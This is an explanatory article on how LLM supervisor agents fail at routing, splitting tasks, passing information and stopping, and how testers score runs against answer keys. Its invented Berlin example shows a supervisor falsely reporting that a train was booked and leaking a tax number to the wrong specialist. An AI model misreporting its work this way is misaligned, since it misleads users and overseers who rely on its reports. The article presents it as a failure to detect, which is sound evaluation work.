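# Routing and task-splitting failures in LLM supervisor agents: wrong, missing and repeated calls, leaked instructions and early stopping

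## What a supervisor agent decides and how each decision can fail

A supervisor agent is a language model that splits a user's request into parts, gives each part to an AI agent that specialises in it, and combines the results into one reply. Developers build such systems when one request needs several kinds of work, each with its own instructions, software and access rights. Even when every specialist does its job properly, the supervisor can fail by calling the wrong one, skipping one, calling one twice, passing on too much or too little information, or stopping too early or too late.

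A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools, which are operations such as looking up an order or sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a tool call as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model writes a structured request that names one operation and its arguments, the developer's software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same mechanism. In its example, the model is asked about the weather in Paris, requests a lookup, receives a temperature of 25°C and only then writes its reply.

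A specialist is an agent with its own instructions and tools for one kind of work. The supervisor usually calls a specialist the same way it calls a tool. *Subagents*, a page from the makers of the LangChain agent framework, describes a design in which the developer wraps each specialist as a tool, so a call to a payroll specialist has the same form as a call to a calculator. Other writers call the supervisor an orchestrator, a manager or a lead agent.

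Working systems vary in how much the supervisor does itself. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the main agent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, writes and runs code itself and uses subagents when it needs to search a large codebase. *AstroGenesis* (Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an astrophysics research assistant in which a planner breaks down the request and a supervisor assigns work to separate agents for literature, observational data, physical modelling and research ideas.

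### The supervisor's loop

In an invented example, an employee writes to a company assistant: "I move from Paris to Berlin on 1 March. Update my tax details, order a laptop and book my train." The supervisor behind the assistant can call six specialists: payroll, IT, travel, facilities, legal and training. This request needs payroll, IT and travel. The supervisor also sees the employee's profile, which includes a tax number.

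The supervisor then works in a loop:

1. It reads the request, any results so far, and the list of specialists with their names and descriptions.
2. It either calls one or more specialists or writes the final answer.
3. For each call it writes a handoff instruction, the text the specialist will work from, such as "Book a train from Paris to Berlin for 1 March."
4. The software starts the specialist, which runs a loop of its own with its own tools and sends back a closing message.
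5. The supervisor reads that message and returns to step 1.

(OpenAI uses "handoff" for something else. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* it means that a specialist takes over the conversation, whereas a supervisor keeps control and owns the reply.)

By default, according to a LangChain tutorial, a specialist receives only the supervisor's request text, and the supervisor receives only the specialist's final message. Specialists also keep no memory between calls unless the developer adds it. If the handoff instruction omits the moving date, the IT specialist has no earlier conversation to find it in. The tutorial also describes a common failure in which a specialist does the work but leaves the results out of its final message, so the supervisor never receives them.

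In Anthropic's version of the loop, the software keeps running while the model calls tools and exits on any other response, including a refusal or a reply cut off by the length limit. Unless the developer adds a step that checks the finished work against the request, the run ends once the supervisor writes an answer, even if no agent has booked the train.

A router is simpler than a supervisor and makes only one choice. The *Multi-Agent Overview* in the documentation for AgentScope, another agent framework, describes a router as a dedicated step, often one model call or a set of fixed rules, that classifies the input and sends it to one or more specialists without keeping any conversation history. A supervisor handling the Berlin request must produce at least eight things, even in a faultless run: three choices of specialist, three handoff instructions, a decision to finish and a final answer.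 If it got each of these right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right in about 66% of runs (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

In practice, one error can lead to others because later decisions build on earlier ones. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) describes a 55-step insurance procedure in which a claim misclassified at intake led to the wrong questions, then a wrong coverage decision and an unresolved claim. That system followed a fixed flowchart, whereas a supervisor free to choose its next call has more chances to recover from an error but can also go wrong in more ways.

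### Five decisions and eight failures

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers, benchmarks and systems and divides the supervisor's work into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Where the specialists already exist, as in the Berlin case, the first decision is whether to make a call. The eight failures below fall under four of these five decisions.

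| Decision | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| When to create or call a sub-agent | Missing call | The supervisor never calls a specialist that the request required. |
| | Poor split | The subtasks overlap, leave out part of the request, or ignore that one depends on another's result. |
| | Repeated call | The supervisor calls a specialist again although neither the instruction nor the situation has changed, so the call can bring no new result. |
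| Whom to delegate to | Wrong call | The supervisor calls a specialist that does not fit the subtask, or one the request does not need. |
| How to communicate | Cross-agent leakage | One specialist's handoff instruction contains content that belongs only to another specialist's work. |
| | Omission | The handoff instruction lacks information the specialist needs. |
| When to stop | Premature termination | The supervisor finishes while a required subtask is still undone. |
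| | Late termination | The supervisor keeps acting after the specialists have completed every required subtask. |

Missing calls are harder to find than wrong ones. The record of a run, called a trace, lists the calls, handoff instructions, results and final answer in order, so a reader can see a call to the legal specialist and ask what it was for. A decision not to call leaves no entry, as Zhang points out, so a tester can find it only by comparing the trace with a list of what the request needed. Splitting is not a separate item among Zhang's five but falls partly under each of the first two. If a supervisor bundles the tax change and the laptop into one subtask for payroll, that bad split leads to a wrong call.

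A repeated call differs from a retry. If the payroll system times out, a second identical call is reasonable because the situation may have changed. Once payroll has confirmed the update, repeating the call achieves nothing, and repeating some actions does harm. For example, a second identical order to IT could result in two laptops.

Wrong calls often result from how the specialists are described. According to LangChain, names and descriptions are the main information the supervisor has for choosing a specialist. If the facilities specialist's description mentions "office equipment", the supervisor may well send it a laptop order.

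Leakage and omission can occur in the same instruction, and fixing one can cause the other. A developer can prevent many omissions by passing every specialist the whole conversation, which LangChain suggests for requests like "schedule it for the same time tomorrow". But each specialist then also receives any private data in the conversation. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of the instructions that models write for other agents, treats the two as separate failures and attributes the difficulty to models not reliably working out what each recipient needs. In one of its setups, a planning agent and a coding agent each write a different file, and models sometimes sent each agent the instructions for the other's file.

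The table lists no failures in combining results, but that step can also go wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,702 traces with a coordination failure, including 219 in which the final step selected, merged or formatted the wrong answer although the agents had supplied usable signals. *MULTILOOP* (2026), a study of information-seeking agents, lists a related error, failing to join data from separate subagents into one table. A mistake in combining results can also cause the failures in the table. For example, a supervisor that misreads payroll's confirmation as a request for more information may call payroll again.

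The stopping decision, for which Zhang found no training method, overlaps with the first decision. A supervisor that finishes without ever calling the travel agent has both missed a call and stopped too early. But a supervisor can also stop too early without missing a call. For example, it may call the travel agent, receive a choice of two trains, and end the run without picking one, leaving the train unbooked.

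Developers report most of these failures from ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, began with 22,848 closed issue reports from 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent behaviour. Orchestration and execution problems were the largest category, at 22.0%. One developer complained that a manager model did not seem to delegate to the other agents, and another that a chain stopped after its first agent. In a third report, tasks repeated in a loop, so the step meant to combine their results never ran. These figures count complaints, so they do not show how often runs fail. Some reports describe defects in the framework's code, where the supervisor's decision may have been sound but the software failed to carry it out. A tester who sees a run stop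 early therefore has to determine whether the supervisor or the framework caused it.

### A faulty run with a perfect-looking answer

In the invented case, suppose the supervisor handles the Berlin request like this:

| Step | What the supervisor does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls payroll to change the tax details from 1 March, giving the tax number | Confirmation of the change |
| 2 | Calls payroll again with the same instruction | The same confirmation |
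| 3 | Calls IT to order a laptop for Berlin, giving the tax number but not the moving date | Confirmation of the order |
| 4 | Writes the final answer: tax details updated, laptop ordered, train booked, everything done | Nothing; the run ends |

Step 2 is a repeated call. The instruction in step 3 contains a leak and an omission. The supervisor never calls travel, and it stops too early, at step 4.

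The employee sees only the final answer, and a correct run could have ended with the same words. The second payroll call changed nothing the employee would notice. The laptop order went through, so the reply doesn't show that the employee's tax number is now in the IT specialist's instruction and perhaps in its logs. The missing date will matter only when the laptop arrives in the wrong week. The claim about the train is false, but the employee cannot tell that from the reply and may find out only on the day of the move.

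Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a reader of the final reply misses. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk with a single scripted agent, planted one fault in each copy, and asked a language model to judge the results. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. For these four types, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, when given only the request and the reply. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

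A run can also complete its task and still break a rule. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in company workflows, gives the example of several service agents who each grant the same customer a credit within their own limit. The total exceeds the company's cap, yet the customer's case closes as a success. The study therefore records task completion and rule violations separately. The leaked tax number should also be recorded separately, since the laptop order succeeds with or without the leak.

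A judge with access to the trace can still miss false claims in the reply. Mohammadi also planted invented promises in the reply, similar to the supervisor's claim about the train. The judge that checked every step did well on the actions but badly on these promises. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 faulty runs. Someone testing a supervisor has to check the reply as well as the actions, by looking in the trace for the call and result that support each claim in the final answer. The trace contains confirmations of the tax change and the laptop, but no call for the train.

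## Writing an answer key and scoring a run against it

To score a run, a tester needs an answer key that states which specialists the request needs, the order to call them in, what information each one needs, and what counts as finished. The tester should write it before the run, because someone who has already read a plausible trace will tend to accept it. Gupta (2026), whose *AgentTrustCI* describes a testing framework for Java agents, warns against automatically updating the expected behaviour from the agent's latest runs. After such an update, nobody can tell a new fault from a change the team approved.

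### What goes into the key

A key for the Berlin request could look like this:

| Part of the key | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required specialists | Payroll, IT and travel, one call each |
| Acceptable alternatives | A second call to the same specialist after an error or an incomplete reply. No other specialist can replace these three. |
| Dependencies | None. The calls may run in any order or all at once. |
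| Information | All three specialists need the moving date and the destination. Payroll also needs the tax number, IT the laptop specification, and travel the rail preference. |
| Finished state | Payroll's records show the new tax details from 1 March. IT's system holds exactly one laptop order, for Berlin. The travel system holds one ticket to Berlin for 1 March. |

The employee's profile contains the laptop specification, the rail preference and the tax number. The departure city is not on the list because, in this example, the travel specialist can look up the employee's current office itself.

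In many requests, one agent needs another's result. If the employee had also asked payroll to refund the train fare, payroll would have to wait for travel to return the price. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) writes the answer key for such requests as a list of groups. IT and travel would form the first group, since neither needs the other's result, and payroll would form the second.

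A key that contains only the expected answer can miss errors in how the agent reached it. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an agent that answers business questions from the data warehouse of Thumbtack, an online marketplace. Their keys could list the data sources an agent must and must not use, the steps of the calculation, and claims the answer must not make. In one run, the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the correct ones, but the agent took them from the wrong table and skipped the breakdown needed to explain the change. Only the ten finance questions had complete keys. In 30 runs on those questions with the stronger model configuration, the agent always produced a finished, plausible answer, but it used a non-standard table in 15 runs and skipped the breakdown in 27.

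A key that lists only the steps is also too weak. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping and geographic data tasks, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but produced exactly correct output on only 12–33% of tasks. The tester should therefore check the finished state in the payroll, IT and travel systems themselves. If the key specifies "exactly one laptop order", this check also catches a supervisor that orders twice.

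### Scoring the choice of specialists

Let R be the set of specialists the key requires and C the set the supervisor called. Four scores compare them:

- **Precision** = |C ∩ R| / |C|, the share of called specialists that the request required.
- **Recall** = |C ∩ R| / |R|, the share of required specialists that the supervisor called.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays low if either part is low.
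- **Exact-set match** = 1 if C and R are identical, and 0 otherwise.

In the faulty Berlin run, the supervisor called payroll twice and IT once, and it never called travel. C is therefore {payroll, IT}. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/3, F1 is 0.8 and exact-set match is 0.

Precision is perfect despite the pointless second payroll call because a set contains each member only once. To count the repeat, the tester compares individual calls and lets each required call match at most one actual call. Two of the supervisor's three calls then match, so precision falls to 2/3. Recall stays at 2/3, so F1 also falls to 2/3.

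When a key requires several calls to one specialist, a scorer that matches calls in order can miss a valid pairing. Suppose the key requires two travel searches, one for any train and one for a direct train, and the supervisor searches for direct trains first and all trains second. The scorer could pair the first search with "any train" and then find no match for "direct train". Arora and colleagues avoid this by using maximum bipartite matching, which finds the largest possible number of pairs.

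F1 can also rank runs in the wrong order. Suppose another supervisor calls all three required specialists, plus legal and facilities, which aren't needed. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75, which is below the faulty run's 0.8 even though this supervisor arranged the train. Because F1 can penalize two harmless extra calls more than one missing call, it's better to report precision and recall separately. Exact-set match gives both runs 0.

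None of these scores depends on the order of the calls, but Gupta's framework has two checks that do. The strict check requires exactly the expected sequence, while the relaxed check requires the expected calls in order but allows others in between. In one of Gupta's test cases, the key permits only a direct lookup of a product, but the agent searches the catalogue first, then does the lookup and gives the right description. The strict check fails this run and the relaxed check would pass it, so the workflow's owner has to decide in advance whether the extra search matters. Neither check suits the Berlin request, where any order is fine, so the tester would leave the sequence empty and keep only the framework's separate rule against repeats. That rule also fails a justified retry.

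### Scoring the information in each instruction

The leakage and omission scores below come from *PerspectiveGap*, the benchmark of instructions written for other agents. They count deliveries, where one delivery is one piece of information reaching one specialist. The Berlin key requires nine deliveries. The date and the destination must each reach three specialists, and the tax number, the laptop specification and the rail preference must each reach one.

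Suppose the payroll instruction contained the date, destination and tax number, and the IT instruction contained the destination, laptop specification and tax number.

| Piece of information | Payroll | IT | Travel (never called) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving date | Correct | Omitted | Omitted |
| Destination | Correct | Correct | Omitted |
| Tax number | Correct | Leaked | Not needed |
| Laptop specification | Not needed | Correct | Not needed |
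| Rail preference | Not needed | Not needed | Omitted |

That makes 5 correct deliveries, 1 leak and 4 omissions. The second payroll call sent the same three pieces to the same specialist, so it does not change the counts.

| Score | Formula | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Required coverage | correct / (correct + omitted) | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| Boundary precision | correct / (correct + leaked) | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
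| Leak count | leaked | 1 |
| Strict pass | 1 if nothing leaked or omitted, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Net match | (correct − leaked − omitted) / (correct + omitted), with a minimum of 0 | (5 − 1 − 4)/9 = 0 |

Three of the four omissions occurred only because the supervisor never called the travel specialist. Specialist recall already reflects that error, and rewriting the handoff instructions would not fix it. The fourth, the missing date in the IT instruction, is the only omission within a call. For the two specialists that the supervisor did call, the key requires six deliveries and the supervisor made five, so coverage is 5/6 and net match is (5 − 1 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Both versions are worth reporting, because a developer who sees only 5/9 may spend a week on the wording of instructions when most of the loss comes from routing.

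Each information score misses something. A supervisor that calls nobody gets a net match of 0 (the formula gives −9/9, which the minimum raises to 0), the same as the faulty run, which completed two of the three subtasks. A supervisor that sends payroll one correct piece and then stops still has a boundary precision of 1. The leak count gives the same weight to a tax number sent to IT as to a laptop specification sent to travel, so a tester concerned with privacy should count sensitive pieces separately. None of the specialist or information scores would change if the final reply were honest about the train, which is covered only by the checks on the finished state and on the claims in the reply.

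The leak count also depends on how the key treats information that a specialist doesn't need but could harmlessly receive. *PerspectiveGap* counts everything unneeded as a leak. Gupta's rules let the tester mark some tool inputs as required and others as forbidden, and they accept any input the key doesn't mention. The employee's job title in the IT instruction would be a leak under *PerspectiveGap*'s rule but acceptable under Gupta's.

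Totals over many runs also depend on how scores are averaged and how missing evidence is treated. Suppose a second run requires one delivery and the supervisor makes it. Pooling the counts of both runs gives a coverage of 6/10 = 0.6, while averaging the two runs' scores gives (0.56 + 1)/2 = 0.78. Pooling, known as micro-averaging, gives long requests more weight. If the software logged the names of the specialists but not their instructions, the leak count is unknown, not 0. Kolli and colleagues leave unknown results out of the average and report separately how much of the data they could score.

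### Two published protocols

In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) tested supervisors at the software company SAP on simulated business events, such as an equipment failure or a month-end close. Their 208 scenarios contain 393 events and 1,051 expected calls. Language models played the specialists, and each released its prepared data only if the instruction identified the right machine, order or customer. A supervisor that left out an order number, for example, got a polite refusal. Depending on the scenario, the supervisor had fewer than 10, 20 to 80, or 200 specialists to choose from.

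The study compared two supervisors. One plans all its calls in advance as a graph and revises the plan when something fails. The other, which uses a method called ReAct, chooses each step after reading the previous results. A judge model then measured what share of the expected facts appeared in the final answer:

| Scenario type | Planner, under 10 specialists | ReAct, under 10 | Planner, 200 specialists | ReAct, 200 |
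|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1–3 specialists needed) | 91% | 96% | 36% | 54% |
| Parallel (independent calls) | 95% | 92% | 52% | 52% |
| Complex (some calls depend on others) | 87% | 74% | 73% | 82% |
| Failure (first reply is incomplete) | 94% | 98% | 32% | 59% |

The sharp fall on simple requests is plausibly due to the difficulty of finding one specialist among 200. But the small and large pools were tested on different scenarios, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pool size. The results for 200 specialists are also uncertain by roughly ±11 to 30 percentage points. The planner generally had higher call precision, while ReAct had higher recall in several of the 200-specialist conditions. In a separate test with 200 specialists, adding a component that merged related events into one task raised the share of expected facts from 34% to 57% for ReAct and from 35% to 56% for the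 planner.

Dhanyamraju and colleagues calculated precision and recall over sets of specialists, so duplicate calls did not count. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a supervisor finds the right specialists, but it suits the failure scenarios poorly. In their example, an equipment specialist's first reply is designed to omit part of the answer, and the supervisor must detect the gap and ask the same specialist again. The answer key lists that specialist twice, but the scoring merges the two entries, so a supervisor that never asks again still gets full recall. Even with this lenient scoring, recall on failure scenarios with 200 specialists was only 28% for the planner and 40% for ReAct. Both seem to have often failed before a retry became relevant, because they never reached the right specialist.

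The score for the final answer does not penalise invented content. If the expected facts for the Berlin request were "tax details updated", "laptop ordered" and "train booked", the faulty run's reply would score 100%. The SAP study reduces this risk by taking its expected facts from data that only the simulated specialists hold. A tester could do the same by requiring the booking reference in the reply.

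*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) reports much better results on a narrower problem. Its Korean system explains health-checkup results, and the test used 120 questions that each combined two to four requirements, such as reviewing a blood pressure trend and recommending lifestyle changes. The answer keys required 277 specialist calls in total. The system called exactly the right set for 113 of the 120 questions (94.2%), with a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.989. These figures imply about 274 correct calls, 6 unnecessary ones and 3 missing ones.

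The test was easier than SAP's in some ways. The system is closer to a router than a supervisor, because it classifies the question once and a fixed table assigns the specialists. Fixed rules also add a specialist that the model missed if the wording of the question clearly shows that one is needed, so the recall measures the model and the rules together. The test also contained no questions that the system should have refused.

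Kim and colleagues say that these scores measure routing, not answer quality, and their own comparison supports this. A version limited to one specialist per question had a recall of only 0.332. Allowing several specialists roughly tripled recall, but the share of answers with a critical failure, such as a wrong value or a misread trend, fell only from 15.0% to 13.3%. The answers did improve in other ways. The main judge model's average score rose from 1.695 to 1.797 out of 2, mostly because the answers were more useful and covered more of each question, and two human evaluators preferred the new answers in about two thirds of cases.

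Neither study's routing scores can show how often a supervisor repeats a call, because SAP's scoring discards repeats and the Korean system removes duplicates before it calls any agents.

### Requests with more than one right answer

A key that accepts only one route will fail correct runs that take another. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports this problem in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Some of the benchmark's test scripts assumed a single solution and, for example, failed an agent that finished a task with typed commands instead of the graphical interface. A manual check of all the runs the scripts had passed found no errors, so in that benchmark only the failures needed a second look. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a procedure for reviewing failures, which sorts each one into a real agent failure, a scoring error, a broken task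 or a case with too little evidence, and diagnoses only the real agent failures.

When either of two specialists can do a job, it is safer for the answer key to list each complete route than to put both specialists in a single list. Suppose a request needs payroll, travel and a laptop, which either IT or facilities can order. If the key is a single list of payroll, IT, facilities and travel, a correct run with three calls gets a recall of 3/4, and a run that orders a laptop from both gets full marks. If the key instead lists one route with IT and one with facilities, the correct run matches one route exactly, and the run with the double order has one call too many for either route. Arora and colleagues support such lists and score each run against the route that fits it best. They describe the result as optimistic because the scorer chooses the route after seeing the run.

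Some tasks have too many routes to list. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, merges several human demonstrations of each task into a graph of screens and accepts any action that follows a recorded link. An agent can therefore combine the start of one demonstration with the end of another, but a valid route that nobody demonstrated still fails.

People who write keys also disagree. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026), three linguists labelled real requests. They agreed on at least one valid tool for 94% of the requests but often disagreed about which tool was best. People disagree more over fine distinctions. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, human agreement on the detailed type of failure was 67.3%, so a model's low score on that question partly reflects unclear labels.

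One disputed entry can change a score noticeably. If a second tester decides that IT does not need the moving date, the Berlin key requires eight deliveries instead of nine. Coverage rises from 0.56 to 0.63 and net match from 0 to 0.125, although the supervisor did nothing differently. It is sensible to have two people write each key separately and treat any entry they cannot agree on as optional, so that it counts neither for nor against the supervisor.

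### Repeated runs

A supervisor may handle the same request differently each time, so one run is weak evidence of reliability. Kolli and colleagues ran each of 50 questions three times. On 41 of them, the stronger model configuration used different tables or interpreted the question differently across runs. The SAP and health-checkup studies do not measure this variation, because SAP's error margins describe differences between scenarios and Kim and colleagues generated one answer per question.

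With n runs of one request, of which c succeed, two formulas summarise the result for any smaller number of runs k:

- **pass@k** = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **all-k** = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k runs succeed. Many papers write it as pass^k.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the supervisor gets the Berlin request right in 8 of 10 runs, pass@3 is 1, because any three runs include at least one success. All-3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts. A supervisor that orders laptops and books trains gets only one attempt, so all-k is the more useful measure.

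All-k should be calculated for each request and then averaged. *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on two company workflows. The best success rate in a single run was 70.8%, and the best reported chance of eight successes in a row was 6.34%. The second figure is almost exactly 70.8% raised to the eighth power, so it appears to have been calculated as if every request were equally likely to fail. Usually some requests are much harder than others. If 70% of requests always succeeded and the rest always failed, the average all-8 would be 70%.

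The tester must also reset the payroll, IT and travel systems between runs. Otherwise the second run may start with the train already booked. A supervisor that finds the booking and skips the travel call has acted correctly, but the call will be scored as missing.

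## Testing whether the supervisor picks the right specialist

A tester can see from low recall that the supervisor missed specialists, but not why. The cause depends largely on how the system selects a specialist, so a good test starts from the selection method.

### How selection works

Most supervisors choose a specialist from a list of names and descriptions, usually through function calling, which presents each one as a tool. The developer can also put the descriptions in the prompt as ordinary text and have the software read the chosen name from the reply. The format seems to matter little. Gillespie and Perry tested both formats with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 agents, and the F1 scores differed by less than one percentage point.

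In both formats, the model may pick the wrong specialist if two descriptions overlap, or overlook the right one if the list is long.

Keyword rules can route messages without a model. A rule might send every message containing "book" to the travel specialist. This is fast and predictable, but it would also misroute "Book me onto the data protection course", which should go to the training specialist.

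Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A separate model converts the request and each specialist's description into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software ranks the specialists by similarity to the request and gives the supervisor a shortlist of only the top few. If the right specialist is not on the shortlist, the supervisor cannot choose it.

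### The Superhuman study

Gillespie and Perry tested selection on the catalogue of a workplace assistant run by the software company Superhuman. The catalogue contains 110 agents with 584 tools. Several agents do nearly the same job, such as Gmail and Outlook for email, or Jira and Asana for managing projects. The model chose tools directly, and each tool belongs to one agent. They varied the catalogue from 10 agents (51 tools) to all 110, always including the general assistant and the two search agents.

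GPT-4o wrote 4,105 test requests. Some named the tool ("send a Gmail") and others only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"). When the request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. Tests that mention the specialists by name will therefore show few errors. The results below cover only requests that did not name a tool.

| Tools in the catalogue | Precision, GPT-5.4 | Recall | F1 | F1 with a 20-tool shortlist |
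|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| 120 | 64.2% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 65.4% |
| 325 | 57.8% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 58.9% |
| 584 | 60.2% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 52.5% |

(Gillespie and Perry calculated F1 for each request and then averaged, so the F1 column does not follow from the precision and recall columns.)

F1 fell by 16 points for GPT-5.4, 23 for GPT-5.1 and 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between the smallest and largest catalogues. All three models now have stronger successors, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. The paper's text ranks GPT-5.4 above GPT-5.1, but in its tables GPT-5.1 scores higher at every size except the full catalogue, so the study doesn't settle which is better.

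GPT-5.4's recall fell by 18 points and its precision by only 8. Part of the drop in recall comes from the scoring. The answer key for each request listed every tool that could do the job, and the average number of valid tools rose from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew. Recall treats all of them as required, as it does with IT and facilities in a single list, so a model that picks only one correct tool gets a recall of 1/2 when two tools are valid and 1/4 when four are.

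Gillespie and Perry also followed 731 requests whose intended tool was present at every size. F1 on these fell from 58.2% to 43.3%, so harder requests did not cause the decline. But the number of valid alternatives could still grow for these requests. The fall in precision is better evidence of real errors, because extra valid tools cannot lower it.

For a supervisor that needs only one suitable tool, the most useful figure is the share of requests for which the model picked at least one valid tool. GPT-5.4 did this for 69% of requests when choosing from the full catalogue.

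A model can miss a valid tool because it fails to find the tool in a long list or because it prefers a similar one. To separate these causes, Gillespie and Perry built an artificial 20-tool shortlist, called an oracle, that always contained every valid tool and filled the remaining places at random. As the catalogue grew, F1 with the oracle fell from 79.0% to 68.8%, so long lists were not the only problem. They call this 10-point decline the confusion gap, and the 16-point difference in F1 between the oracle and a real shortlist at full catalogue size the retrieval gap.

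These two numbers do not divide the causes cleanly:

- The confusion gap includes some of the scoring effect described above, because the number of valid tools also grew for the oracle.
- The oracle's random fillers are easier to reject than the similar tools on a real shortlist, so real confusion is probably worse.
- The oracle listed valid tools first, and the model favoured tools near the top. Shuffling the list lowered the oracle's score by about 4 points.
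- The real shortlist left out every valid tool on only about 9% of requests. Such complete misses can explain at most 9 of the 16 points in the retrieval gap. The rest must come from other causes, such as shortlists that contained only some of the valid tools or similar tools that misled the model.

**General agents chosen for specific requests.** In 19% of its picks from the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 chose a general-purpose agent for a request that belonged to a more specific one. In the Berlin example, the supervisor might send the tax request to an agent described as "answers any question about working here" instead of to payroll. Another 14% of picks went to an unrelated kind of tool, and only about 3% went to a similar tool that was wrong for the request. The last figure is low partly because near-equivalents often counted as correct.

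A 20-tool shortlist from embedding search raised F1 on the full catalogue by 10 to 11 points for all three models. For GPT-5.4, the share of wrong picks that went to general agents fell from 19% to 4%, and the share of requests for which it picked at least one valid tool rose from 69% to 80%. But the shortlist itself caused a miss on about 9% of requests, which better judgement by the supervisor cannot recover. The search added about 50 milliseconds per request.

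The shortlist may add less than 10 points for some kinds of request. On the 731 requests that Gillespie and Perry tested at every catalogue size, it added only 3.1 points with the full catalogue, possibly because three of the ten agents in the smallest catalogue were general ones. A shortlist that steers requests away from general agents would help least when a general agent is the right choice.

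The search method also matters. A shortlist based on matching words scored 32.8%, below the 42.1% for no shortlist, because many of these tools share the same vocabulary. Asking a model to choose agents first and then tools within them scored 47.9%. The model chose only 1.2 agents on average and left out the right one in 17% of cases. The length of the shortlist mattered less, with similar results for 10 to 50 tools.

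Three linguists labelled 1,435 requests from real users. With a shortlist, F1 on the full catalogue rose from 27.9% to 44.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 36.2% to 46.0% and from 32.2% to 45.5% for the other two models. Real requests contain misspellings, fragments and unclear aims that the synthetic ones lacked. Even with the shortlist, only 60% of real requests received at least one correct tool, compared with 80% of synthetic ones. GPT-5.4 had proposed the five candidates that the linguists rated for each request. This could have favoured it, but without a shortlist it still scored lowest of the three models.

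Supervisors can score much higher when they choose among a few clearly different specialists. Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science*, report that their supervisor chose the correct agent out of six 90% of the time. The agents had jobs as distinct as reviewing literature and simulating catalysts. Scores on the Superhuman catalogue were much lower, even with ten agents. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that overlap between specialists matters as well as their number.

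### What a 26-case test can show

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower question of what a router needs to read to choose well. Its router assigns each task to one of four actions rather than to a specialist: call a tool, run code, split the task up, or answer by reasoning alone. Each task has a written description and a set of flags, simple labels that a rule can check. The flags agree with the description in 16 of the 26 cases. In the other 10, the description is clear but the flags are missing or misleading.

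| Router | All 26 cases | 16 cases with accurate flags | 10 cases with misleading or missing flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Rule that matches keywords and flags | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Text matcher that reads the description | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The text matcher compares the words of the description with a fixed sample text for each action and gives rare words more weight. It got all ten misleading cases right without a language model, so those cases do not need sophisticated reasoning. The rule failed because it relied on flags that no longer matched the task. The test is small, but it supports this conclusion because every router faced the same 26 cases.

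The test doesn't show how the routers would rank in real use. Chen and colleagues chose the ten misleading cases to defeat flag matching, which largely explains why the rule scored 0% on them. Its overall score of 62% depends on the mix of cases, and would be 90% if only 10 cases in 100 had misleading flags.

The top scores are also too close to the maximum to separate the better routers. Claude got all 26 cases right, and the text matcher got 24. With so few cases, the 95% intervals allow a true accuracy as low as 87% for Claude and as high as 98% for the text matcher. A language model may well route harder requests better, but ranking the two would take more cases, including some that both get wrong.

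### When the topic matches but the specialist is unsuitable

A specialist can match the topic of a request and still be unable to do the work. One EAIR workflow tests this with a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The supervisor has 12 hours to get it reviewed and can choose a legal, commercial or general reviewer. Each reviewer first rates its own ability and estimates how long it will need. The contract allows personal data to go to any country, which breaks a company policy that only the legal reviewer can open. But the legal reviewer gives a cautious estimate of several days.

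Ma and colleagues ran this workflow 240 times with ten models. In 149 runs (62%), the supervisor did not send the contract to the legal reviewer. The general reviewer received 57% of the contracts and caught the forbidden clause in 35% of them, while the legal reviewer caught it in 84% of the contracts it received. All ten models made this mistake, at rates ranging from 17% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3.

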